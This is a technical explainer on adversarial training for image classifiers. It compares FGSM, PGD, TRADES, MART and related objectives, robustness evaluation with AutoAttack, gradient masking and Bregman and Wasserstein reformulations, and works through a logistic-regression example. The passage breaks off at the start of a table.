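# How adversarial training objectives relate: FGSM, projected gradient descent and TRADES

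## What adversarial training is and how its results are measured

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to cause an error. During training, a search procedure changes each example to make the network do badly, and the network then learns from the changed example. Most research on the method has used image classifiers. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) called it the most effective defence in practice, but far from a complete one. Versions of adversarial training differ mainly in their objective, the quantity that training minimises.

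### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in an image as a long list of numbers, x, and returns a probability for each class. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, a logit zᵢ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, usually cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true label y. Cross-entropy is zero when p_y is one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. If it is below ln 2, about 0.69, the answer must be correct, because the true class has more than half of the probability.

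Ordinary training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) explains that this gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest for small changes to the input.

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph of a panda and changed every pixel value by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of the input gradient. That is about the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. The classifier, GoogLeNet, gave "panda" a probability of 57.7% for the original picture and "gibbon" 99.3% for the altered one. The cross-entropy loss rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96.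 The two pictures look the same to a person, and researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that many small changes can add up to a large one. For a linear score with n inputs and weights of average size m, changes of size ε that all push the score in the same direction shift it by εmn. An image has so many inputs that this shift can be large even when ε is small.

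### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In most work on the objectives discussed here, the attacker tries to make the network predict any wrong class, knows everything about the network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting), and may add any change δ of size at most ε to the image.

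A norm measures the size of a list of numbers, here the changes an attacker makes to the pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, so a limit on it caps the change to each pixel value separately, and the attacker can change all of them by the full amount at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, so under a limit on it, a larger change to one pixel value reduces how much the attacker can change the others.

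Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Older papers often use 0.031, which is almost the same limit. A common ℓ2 limit is 0.5. On a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, which has 3,072 values, this lets the attacker change a single value by half the range, or every value by a little over two levels.

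These limits are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, took its limits from the literature, where researchers had set them so that no allowed change should alter an input's true label. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real attackers poorly, but defend them because they are precise and because a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. The poor match matters less for comparing objectives, provided that every network is tested against the same set of changes.

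### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the task in the form that most later work starts from. For n training images it comes to:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the network with those weights, and ℓ for the loss. The condition under the maximum is the threat model's limit on each change δ. For one image and a fixed network, the inner maximisation searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, the training program alternates between the two, perturbing each image in a small batch and then updating the weights on the perturbed images as it would on ordinary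 ones.

If the average worst-case loss were close to zero, almost no allowed change to an input would fool the network, whichever attack produced it. This holds only for the true maximum loss, and in a deep network the search for it can stop at a lower, local maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the local maxima had very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that gradient search does nearly as well as any gradient-based attack can, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist.

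FGSM training replaces the inner search with a single step along the sign of the input gradient. PGD training takes several smaller steps and, after each, pulls the result back into the allowed set. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty, with weight β, on the largest change that the search can cause in the network's own prediction. (FGSM and PGD are also the names of attacks, so a paper may well test a PGD-trained network with PGD.)

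To put a number on a change of prediction, one needs a measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are. The usual one in TRADES is KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is never negative, and is zero only when p and q are equal. Suppose a two-class network gives (0.9, 0.1) on a clean image and (0.6, 0.4) on the perturbed one. The divergence from the first to the second is about 0.23, and from the second to the first is about 0.31, so the order matters. Cross-entropy is the special case in which p assigns probability 1 to the true label y, so every other term of the sum is zero and only −log q_y remains.

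### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and boundary error

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly, is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Zhang and colleagues connect the two by splitting the errors:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

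The first term on the right is the clean error. The second is the boundary error, the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across the boundary into another class.

The balance between clean error and boundary error can differ greatly between networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested two published networks with AutoAttack, their fixed set of four strong attacks. The TRADES network had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08%. Its clean error was therefore 15.08%, and its boundary error, the share of images it classified correctly until they were attacked, was 31.84%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a lower clean error, 12.86%, but a higher boundary error, 43.10%. Different teams trained the two networks,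 so the objective may not account for the whole difference.

All such robust accuracies are upper bounds. To count an image as truly robust one would have to rule out every allowed change, and a failed attack shows only that this particular search found nothing. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method. (The boundary errors above are, by the same token, lower bounds.)

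How loose the bound is depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested one TRADES network, trained with β = 6, against several attacks. Its accuracy was 56.61% under 20-step PGD, 61.38% under the older DeepFool attack, and 81.24% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Comparing results from different attacks can therefore be misleading. The summary table by Bai and colleagues lists TRADES at 84.03%, next to several methods at around 50%, but the TRADES figure comes from the Carlini–Wagner attack on a network trained with β = 1. That network scored 49.14% under 20-step PGD, the attack used for many of the other entries.

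Certification methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein mention a network for handwritten digits with a proven robust accuracy of 93.32%, on which AutoAttack found 93.96%, so the true value lies between two figures less than one percentage point apart. Bounds this close are rare, and the proven figure is often far below the true value for networks that were not trained with certification in mind.

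### PGD-20, AutoAttack and gradient masking

Most papers on these objectives report PGD-20, AutoAttack or both. PGD-20 is a single PGD attack of 20 steps, normally on the cross-entropy loss. The experimenter fixes the step size in advance; Zhang and colleagues used 0.003 with a perturbation limit of 0.031. PGD-20 takes little compute, but its result depends on the loss and step size.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the evaluator has nothing to tune. The first attack increases the cross-entropy loss using Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that starts with a large step and halves it when progress stalls. The second uses Auto-PGD with a different loss and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that moves it into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes. An image counts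 as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein ran this on 49 published networks without random components and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, by more than ten points in 13 of them. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the TRADES network from 56.43% to 53.08%, so TRADES kept its lead of about nine points. Zhang and colleagues had already raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 on that TRADES network, which lowered its accuracy by only 0.18 points. Using different kinds of attack therefore seems to matter more than running one for longer.

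AutoAttack is still the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). It also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and running a reduced version loosens that bound. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of the four attacks, with 40 steps instead of 100, and reported accuracies about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that at ε = 8/255 the altered images are so easy to detect that a real attack would rarely succeed. This is a fair objection about practical security, but it has little bearing on which of two training objectives leaves fewer errors within the allowed perturbation.

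A worse problem for measurement is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are no use for finding adversarial examples although such examples exist. Large logits are enough to cause it. The input gradient of the cross-entropy, as Croce and Hein write it out, is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

and every coefficient in it shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches one. Take two classes and a true-class logit that leads by 5: the coefficients have size 0.007. Multiply all the logits by ten and every decision stays the same, but the coefficients drop to about 2 × 10⁻²², and computer arithmetic can round the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and reports a robust network. The second loss in AutoAttack avoids this by dividing one difference of logits by another, so that rescaling cancels out. The distortion can be total: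 one network in the study by Croce and Hein kept 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the full set.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed warning signs of gradient masking. A defence is suspect if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, if attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks with it, if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses, or if a larger ε (even an unlimited one) fails to lower the accuracy. Seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on masking, and they judged PGD training to be one of the two that did not. Passing these checks doesn't rule out masking, though. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, built a counterexample that passes them and still owes its apparent robustness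 to masking.

### The usual test beds

Nearly all the image experiments use a few datasets and network designs:

- MNIST: small greyscale scans of handwritten digits, usually with a generous ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, since the pixels are almost all black or white.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, usually with ε = 8/255.
- ImageNet: over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, often with ε = 4/255.
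- ResNet-18: a network of 18 layers with shortcut connections that carry a signal past groups of layers.
- WideResNet: the same design with more channels per layer; WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic version.

Most of the useful evidence comes from CIFAR-10, because PGD training and TRADES perform almost identically on MNIST. Under the same 40-step attack, Zhang and colleagues report MNIST accuracy of 96.01% for PGD training and 96.07% for TRADES.

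### What each kind of evidence can establish

Two objectives can reach similar accuracies for unrelated reasons, so accuracy tables alone can't show how the objectives relate. Algebra can show that changing a single term turns one formula into another. This holds for every network and dataset, but it doesn't show how much the term matters in training. When ε is very small, the difference between objectives can be described more simply as a penalty on gradients or curvature. This description is exact only in the limit, and whether 8/255 is small enough has to be tested by experiment. Theorems connect the quantity that training lowers to the errors that people care about, but only under their stated assumptions, and usually for the true inner maximum, which no training run computes. Simplified problems that can be solved by hand can prove that accuracy and robustness sometimes conflict, but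 not whether they must conflict on photographs.

Measuring the size of an effect requires experiments. Readers can attribute a difference in accuracy to the objective only if the comparison keeps the architecture, data, ε and attack the same, and then only for that setting. A stronger attack can disprove a claim of robustness, but failing to break the model doesn't prove the claim. Measurements of gradients, curvature or internal features can show whether networks with equal scores compute different things, though not by themselves why. Experiments on text test how much carries over to inputs made of words, where a change of 8/255 has no direct meaning and the threat model has to be defined differently.

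## The objectives written as one formula

Anyone who writes an adversarial training objective has to decide which altered copy x′ of each image to train on, and how to penalise the network's answer on that copy. FGSM training, PGD training and TRADES settle these two points differently, but all of them fit one template:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,a\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y_i,\,p(x_i)\big) + b\,w_i\,D\big(t_i,\,p(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

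Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities on x, and CE(t, q) = −Σ t_k log q_k is cross-entropy with a general target t, which reduces to −log q_y for a true label y. The weights are a on the clean loss, b on the robustness term (β in TRADES), and wᵢ on image i. D measures how far the prediction on x′ is from a target t, which can be the true label or the network's own clean prediction. An attack finds x′ by maximising some quantity within the threat model. This is usually D itself, though some methods maximise one quantity in the attack and penalise another in training.

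### The three algorithms

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mixture of clean and perturbed images. For each batch, their method runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the label's cross-entropy with respect to each input.
2. Form x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient).
3. Add the loss on x, with weight α, to the loss on x′, with weight 1 − α. They used α = 0.5 in every experiment.
4. Update the weights, treating x′ as a fixed input.

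The gradient in the last step doesn't account for how a change in the weights would change the attack, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. The method compensates by computing new perturbations for every batch. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this training cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a control experiment, training with a random change of +ε or −ε to each pixel left the error at 86.2%, so almost all of the benefit came from the direction of the change rather than its size.

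Many later papers drop the loss on clean images. Mądry and colleagues derive this version from the min-max problem by replacing the loss in the inner maximisation with a linear approximation. FGSM solves this simplified problem, so training uses the FGSM counterpart of each image in place of the original.

PGD training keeps the original inner problem and searches harder:

1. Start from a random point in the allowed set around x.
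2. Compute the input gradient of the label's cross-entropy at the current point and move by a step α along its sign.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ limit, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original.
4. Repeat the move and the projection a fixed number of times, then update the weights on the final point alone.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each move is

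$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y,\,p(x^{t}))\big)$$

For example, suppose a colour value is 120, the limit is 8 levels and the step size is 2. If the random start is 125 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection clips to 128. The weight update again treats the final point as fixed. Danskin's theorem, a standard result on min-max problems, justifies this when the attack has found the true maximum, but treating the point as fixed is an approximation when the maximum is only local.

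TRADES changes both the attack and the penalty:

1. Compute the clean prediction p(x) and hold it fixed during the attack.
2. Start from x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on each value.
3. Take K signed gradient steps that increase the divergence between p(x) and p(x′), projecting after each.
4. Update the weights on CE(y, p(x)) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)), differentiating through both predictions.

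The TRADES attack would fail without the noise added to its starting point. At x′ = x the two predictions agree, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Each step follows the sign of the gradient, so a search that began exactly at the clean image would never leave it. PGD training does not have this problem because the label's cross-entropy normally has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

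For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of size 0.007 and a perturbation limit of 0.031, so the starting noise is about 3% of the limit. They found that β between 1 and 10 gave networks that were both robust and accurate. They also point out that the robustness term does not contain the label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

### Virtual adversarial training, logit pairing and MART

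Virtual adversarial training, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues designed for datasets with few labelled examples, is a close forerunner of TRADES. It also adds to the clean loss a KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions. To find the perturbation, it takes a small random displacement, computes the gradient of the divergence there, and rescales that gradient to length ε, usually in the ℓ2 norm. This is one round of power iteration, a way of finding the direction in which the divergence curves most sharply. The weight update treats the clean prediction as a constant, whereas in TRADES the gradient also passes through that prediction. Zhang and colleagues list virtual adversarial training among earlier regularisation methods and cite its lack of a theoretical guarantee as one difference from TRADES.

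Adversarial logit pairing attacks the label's cross-entropy, as PGD training does, and then minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(y,p(x')) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,p(x)) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2$$

where z stands for the logits. Its attack looks for the input with the highest label loss, while its extra penalty concerns the distance between logits. The two need not have the same maximum, and later attacks undid much of the robustness first reported for the method.

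MART, by Yisen Wang and colleagues, gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong. It multiplies the KL term by 1 − p_y(x), so an image whose true class has a clean probability of 0.9 counts for 0.1, and one at 0.3 counts for 0.7. It also compares the perturbed prediction with the label, using a boosted cross-entropy that penalises the strongest wrong class as well:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(y,q) = -\log q_y - \log\big(1-\max_{k\neq y} q_k\big)$$

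| Method | Weight on clean loss | What the attack maximises | What the perturbed output is compared with | Attack steps | Weight per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow's mixed loss | ½ | Label cross-entropy | True label | 1 | Equal |
| FGSM training, perturbed images only | 0 | Label cross-entropy | True label | 1 | Equal |
| PGD training | 0 | Label cross-entropy | True label | Several, often 10 | Equal |
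| Virtual adversarial training | 1 | KL from the clean output | Own clean output | Usually 1 | Equal |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 1 − α | Label cross-entropy | True label and own clean logits | Several | Equal |
| TRADES | 1 | Divergence from the clean output | Own clean output | Several, often 10 | Equal |
| MART | 0 | Label cross-entropy | True label and own clean output | Several, often 10 | 1 − p_y(x) on the KL term |

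In these columns, TRADES is most similar to virtual adversarial training and less similar to PGD training. The entries follow the original methods, but papers that compare them sometimes change the details. In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) add a clean loss to PGD training in most of their experiments. They also apply MART's boosted cross-entropy to the clean image and have the attack maximise the KL term, which they acknowledge is a change to the attack. Rows called "PGD" in two different tables may therefore refer to different objectives.

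### Three exact links

FGSM is the special case of PGD that starts at the clean image and takes one step with α = ε. Each pixel value changes by ε or not at all, so the result is already inside the allowed set and the projection has no effect. The result is therefore x + ε · sign(gradient), which is the FGSM formula. With a random start, even single-step PGD differs from FGSM.

The next link concerns the penalty in TRADES. Zhang and colleagues write it as a cross-entropy between two predictions, while their released code uses KL divergence. For any two lists of probabilities,

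$$\mathrm{CE}(p,q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

H is the entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it puts all of it on one. The attack doesn't change p(x), so the entropy stays constant during the search and both versions lead to the same x′. The weight update changes p(x), so during training the extra β · H(p(x)) in the cross-entropy version pushes the network towards confident clean predictions. At β = 6, this term can be larger than the rest of the loss.

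PGD training and TRADES differ by one substitution. Add and subtract the clean loss in the PGD objective:

$$-\log p_y(x') = \mathrm{CE}(y,p(x)) + \sum_k y_k\big[\log p_k(x)-\log p_k(x')\big]$$

Since y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, the sum has one non-zero term. The clean loss does not depend on x′, so the attack that maximises the left side also maximises the sum. Written out in the same way, TRADES is

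$$\mathrm{CE}(y,p(x)) + \beta\sum_k p_k(x)\big[\log p_k(x)-\log p_k(x')\big]$$

TRADES replaces the label weights y_k with the clean probabilities p_k(x) and multiplies the sum by a factor β. Goodfellow's mixed loss keeps the label weights and multiplies the sum by ½, because averaging the clean and adversarial losses is the same as adding half the increase to the clean loss. All three objectives therefore equal the clean loss plus a weighted sum of the same bracket, multiplied by ½ for the mixed loss, 1 for PGD training and β for TRADES.

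Subtracting one sum from the other leaves Σ (y_k − p_k(x)) [log p_k(x) − log p_k(x′)]. This vanishes as the clean prediction approaches the label, provided the logarithms don't grow too fast. With two classes it has a simple form. If s is the score in favour of the true class, meaning its logit minus the other one, and the attack lowers it to s′, then

$$\text{label term} - \text{KL term} = \big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,(s-s')$$

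Suppose an attack lowers an image's score from 6 to 1. The wrong class has probability 0.0025 on the clean image, the label term is 0.311 and the KL term is 0.298. Because the two terms are close, PGD training on this image is almost the same as TRADES with β = 1.

If the clean prediction is confident but wrong, PGD training moves the perturbed prediction towards the label, while the penalty in TRADES moves it towards that wrong prediction. In TRADES, only the clean loss then works to correct the error.

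### A worked example

Logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, is simple enough to work through by hand. Let the weights be w = (2, −1) with no constant term, the input x = (0.6, 0.4), the label +1, and the ℓ∞ limit ε = 0.1. The score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. Because the label is +1, this score is also the margin, which is how far the score is on the correct side of zero.

To do the most damage, the attacker lowers the first input and raises the second, which gives x′ = (0.5, 0.5) and a margin of 0.5. In a linear model the gradient has the same sign everywhere, so FGSM finds this point in one step, and PGD reaches the same corner if it has enough steps. FGSM training on perturbed images and PGD training are therefore the same thing here. For a label of +1 or −1, their common objective has a closed form:

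$$\log\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w^{\top}x)\big)$$

The ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, is 3, so the attack reduces the margin by 0.3. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this with weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. In adversarial training the penalty is inside the logarithm, so it fades once the margin is large, whereas the weight decay penalty does not. They also found weight decay harsher in practice. On MNIST a coefficient of 0.0025 was already too large, although adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25.

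The probability of the correct class is 0.690 on the clean input and 0.622 on the perturbed one. From these follow the values of every objective:

| Objective | Loss on this example |
|---|---|
| Clean training | 0.371 |
| Half clean, half FGSM | 0.423 |
| FGSM or PGD training on x′ alone | 0.474 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 0.381 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 0.431 |

The attack raises the label loss by 0.103, but the KL term is only 0.0100. The gap is 0.310 × 0.3 = 0.093, as the two-class formula predicts. TRADES would need a β of about 10 to penalise this uncertain example as heavily as PGD training does, but only 1.04 for the image whose score fell from 6 to 1. TRADES therefore concentrates its penalty more than PGD training does on images that the network already classifies with confidence. The factor 1 − p_y(x) in MART counteracts this.

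Writing the TRADES penalty as a cross-entropy adds the entropy of the clean prediction, 0.619, which raises the penalty to 0.629. The whole loss at β = 6 then rises from 0.431 to 4.146. Nearly all of the new penalty comes from the clean prediction's uncertainty, and very little comes from the attack.

The example also shows that the search in TRADES can end at an input on which the model is more sure of the right answer, because KL divergence grows when the prediction moves in either direction. At the opposite corner, (0.7, 0.3), the margin rises to 1.1 and the divergence is 0.0092, slightly below the 0.0100 at the harmful corner but still a local maximum. The starting noise determines which way the gradient points, so about half of all runs would end at such an input. The split may not be even in deep networks, which have more classes and curved scores, but TRADES still penalizes any change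 in the prediction, including helpful changes.

### The Bregman view: one jump or two

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, place both objectives in a wider family of distances. Take a strictly convex function ψ, one whose graph curves upwards. The Bregman divergence from q to p is the height of ψ at p above the tangent drawn at q:

$$\Delta_\psi(p,q) = \psi(p)-\psi(q)-\langle\nabla\psi(q),\,p-q\rangle$$

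When ψ is the negative entropy, the Bregman divergence Δ(p, q) is KL(p ‖ q). Cross-entropy with a label is also a KL divergence, so every term in both objectives can be written using Δ. PGD training minimises Δ(y, p(x′)), the divergence between the label and the perturbed prediction. TRADES minimises Δ(y, p(x)) + β · Δ(p(x), p(x′)), which compares the label with the clean prediction and the clean prediction with the perturbed one. An exact identity for Bregman divergences relates Δ(y, p(x′)) to the unweighted sum of the two TRADES divergences, and the remaining term in that identity is the difference between the label sum and the KL sum found above. Other choices of ψ would give other pairs of objectives related in the same way.

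Wu and colleagues prove that for two classes the TRADES loss at β = 1 is no larger than the PGD loss if the clean prediction lies between the label and the perturbed prediction. The worked example fits this result, with a TRADES loss of 0.381 and a PGD loss of 0.474. The proof assumes that x′ is harder to classify than x. At the helpful corner of the example, where x′ is easier to classify, the inequality reverses, with a TRADES loss of 0.380 and a label loss of 0.287.

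They also argue that TRADES is easier to optimise because its loss is smaller. This doesn't follow, because dividing any loss by ten makes it smaller but leaves the problem just as hard.

The same idea led Wu and colleagues to a new method, FAIT, which takes an intermediate point from the attack's path and penalises the two shorter jumps instead of the long one. Halfway along the path in the worked example, at a margin of 0.65, the two jumps add up to 0.0050, half of the original 0.0100. FAIT tolerates a larger β, perhaps partly because its penalty is smaller. That can't be the only reason, though, if the measurements hold. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, they found that the robustness of TRADES stopped improving once β exceeded 9, and that FAIT at its best setting scored higher under AutoAttack.

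Their other proposal, MER, rewards high-entropy predictions. For two classes, they prove that if two networks make the same decisions throughout the allowed set, the one with higher entropy has the smaller KL term. In some cases, the proof also assumes that the gap between clean and perturbed probabilities is the same in both networks. Using cross-entropy instead of KL in TRADES penalises the entropy of clean predictions, which pushes in the opposite direction to MER.

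### What decoupled KL says about the gradients

Loss values don't show how an objective changes the network. For that one needs the gradients with respect to the logits, written z for the clean image and z′ for the perturbed one:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_j} = p_j(x')-p_j(x)$$

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k p_j(x)\,p_k(x)\,\big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\big]$$

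The gradient for the perturbed logits is the same as that of cross-entropy with the clean prediction as a soft label, a target spread over several classes. The gradient for the clean logits is the same as that of a weighted squared error between differences of logits, with the weights p_j p_k and the perturbed logits held constant. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* that KL divergence and the sum of these two losses have the same gradients, so training proceeds identically even though the loss values differ.

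PGD training acts only on the perturbed logits, with gradient p(x′) − y, while TRADES acts on both the clean and perturbed logits. In the worked example, the KL term pulls the perturbed score up with strength 0.068 and the clean score down with strength 0.064. At β = 6, the downward pull on the clean score is 0.385, more than the upward pull of 0.310 from the clean loss. The same weights produce both scores, and a small training step on them still raises both. But the KL penalty works against confidence on clean images, which nothing in PGD training does directly.

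If a method holds the clean prediction fixed, the squared-error part has no gradient and only the soft-label part remains. This happens in virtual adversarial training and in knowledge distillation, where a small network learns to imitate a larger, fixed one. Cui and colleagues altered the loss so that the squared-error part always has an effect. They also based the weights in the squared error on statistics for each class instead of a single image's prediction. Standard TRADES already differentiates through both predictions, so only the class statistics substantially change it.

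### Wasserstein robustness: a shared budget

The Bregman and decoupled-KL views describe the penalty and keep an attacker with the same limit for every image. Wasserstein distributional robustness instead treats the whole dataset as a probability distribution and lets the attacker replace it with any other distribution that is close enough. Wasserstein distance measures closeness by how far images must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. Under this limit, the attacker can change one image a lot if it changes others only a little.

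Earlier work by Aman Sinha and colleagues had connected this setting to PGD training but did not cover TRADES, whose penalty needs the clean and the perturbed image at once. Bui and colleagues solved this by duplicating the data. Each example becomes a triple of movable image, clean image and label, and changing the clean image or the label costs infinitely much. A function g of the triple then defines the method. For PGD training, g contains the label loss on the movable image, and for TRADES it is the clean loss plus β times the KL term. The min-max problem over distributions turns into

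$$\min_{\theta,\ \lambda\ge 0}\ \ \lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{g(x',x,y)-\lambda\,c(x',x)\big\}\Big]$$

where c is the cost of moving x to x′ and λ is a price per unit of movement. The training program learns this price along with the network.

Setting c to infinity beyond distance ε recovers the ordinary methods. Inside the allowed set, the λ term is then λ(ε − c), which is never negative. The minimum over λ is therefore at λ = 0, where the term vanishes and each image has its own hard limit again. The unification is exact and holds almost by construction, and its practical contribution is the softer limit.

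Bui and colleagues replaced the infinite penalty for exceeding ε with a steep finite one and dropped the projection. If the attacks in a batch moved the images less than ε on average, the penalty is reduced and the next attacks go further. On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.82% to 54.45% for TRADES and from 52.12% to 52.98% for PGD training, while clean accuracy fell by 0.77 and 0.33 points. These gains are small and might come simply from training on slightly larger perturbations. By the end of training with the soft version of PGD, 77.9% of the pixel changes exceeded ε, and the average ℓ∞ size of the perturbations had grown from 0.031 to 0.034.

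Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extend TRADES itself in this direction. They keep the clean loss and let the attacker in the robustness term spread a budget over the dataset, limiting the root mean square of the distances. If the limit applies to the largest distance instead, the objective is ordinary TRADES, as they had shown in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023). For small budgets δ there is a formula for the best attack. Writing g for the input gradient of the attacked loss, it moves each image to

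$$x' = x + \delta\,\frac{\|g\|_1}{\Upsilon}\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \Upsilon = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|_1^2}$$

This is FGSM with a different step size for each image. Suppose a dataset has two images with gradient norms of 3 and 1, and the budget is 8/255. The first image, which is more sensitive, moves by 10.7/255 and the second by 3.6/255. If the budget instead limited the largest distance, both would move by 8/255 and the attack would be plain FGSM, which the 2023 paper recovers as a special case.

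This formula can't use the divergence in TRADES to find the attack, because the divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, which is also why TRADES needs the Gaussian start. Bai, He and colleagues instead use a ratio of logit differences as the attack loss. That loss is flat once an image is misclassified, so the attacker uses none of its budget on images that are already misclassified. For the weight update, they return to the cross-entropy between the two predictions, including the entropy term.

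Bai, He and colleagues used the method to retrain five published CIFAR-10 networks for at most 20 epochs (passes through the data), with β = 6 and a budget of 8/255. For the original TRADES network, accuracy rose from 42.99% to 50.53% under the distributional attack and from 57.05% to 59.99% under an ordinary 20-step attack, while clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 83.71%. Retraining only the last layer made both kinds of robustness worse. All five networks gained accuracy against the distributional attack, but the three originally trained with extra real or synthetic images lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points against the ordinary one. The researchers suggest training from scratch on both threats together to fix this, but leave it for later because of the computation required. They didn't test with AutoAttack, so the TRADES network's gain of about three points against the ordinary attack may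 shrink under a stronger test.

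## What the objectives become when perturbations are small

Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. The input gradient then directly gives the most damaging perturbation, so a formula can replace the inner maximum. The training objective becomes the clean loss plus a penalty built from the network's derivatives. For both FGSM and PGD training, this penalty is the size of the input gradient, while for TRADES it involves the gradients of all the class probabilities. At ε = 8/255, these formulas can be badly wrong for a deep network, and they omit the curvature that makes one-step attacks differ from many-step ones.

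### Logistic regression, where one step is exact

As the worked example showed, FGSM finds the worst change for logistic regression in one step, for any ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% after an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25.

Weight decay adds the same c‖w‖₁ to every example's loss, for some coefficient c, while the adversarial penalty depends on the margin. With the weights of the worked example, (2, −1), and with ε and c both 0.1, the extra loss is:

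| Clean margin | Added by the attack | Added by weight decay |
|---|---|---|
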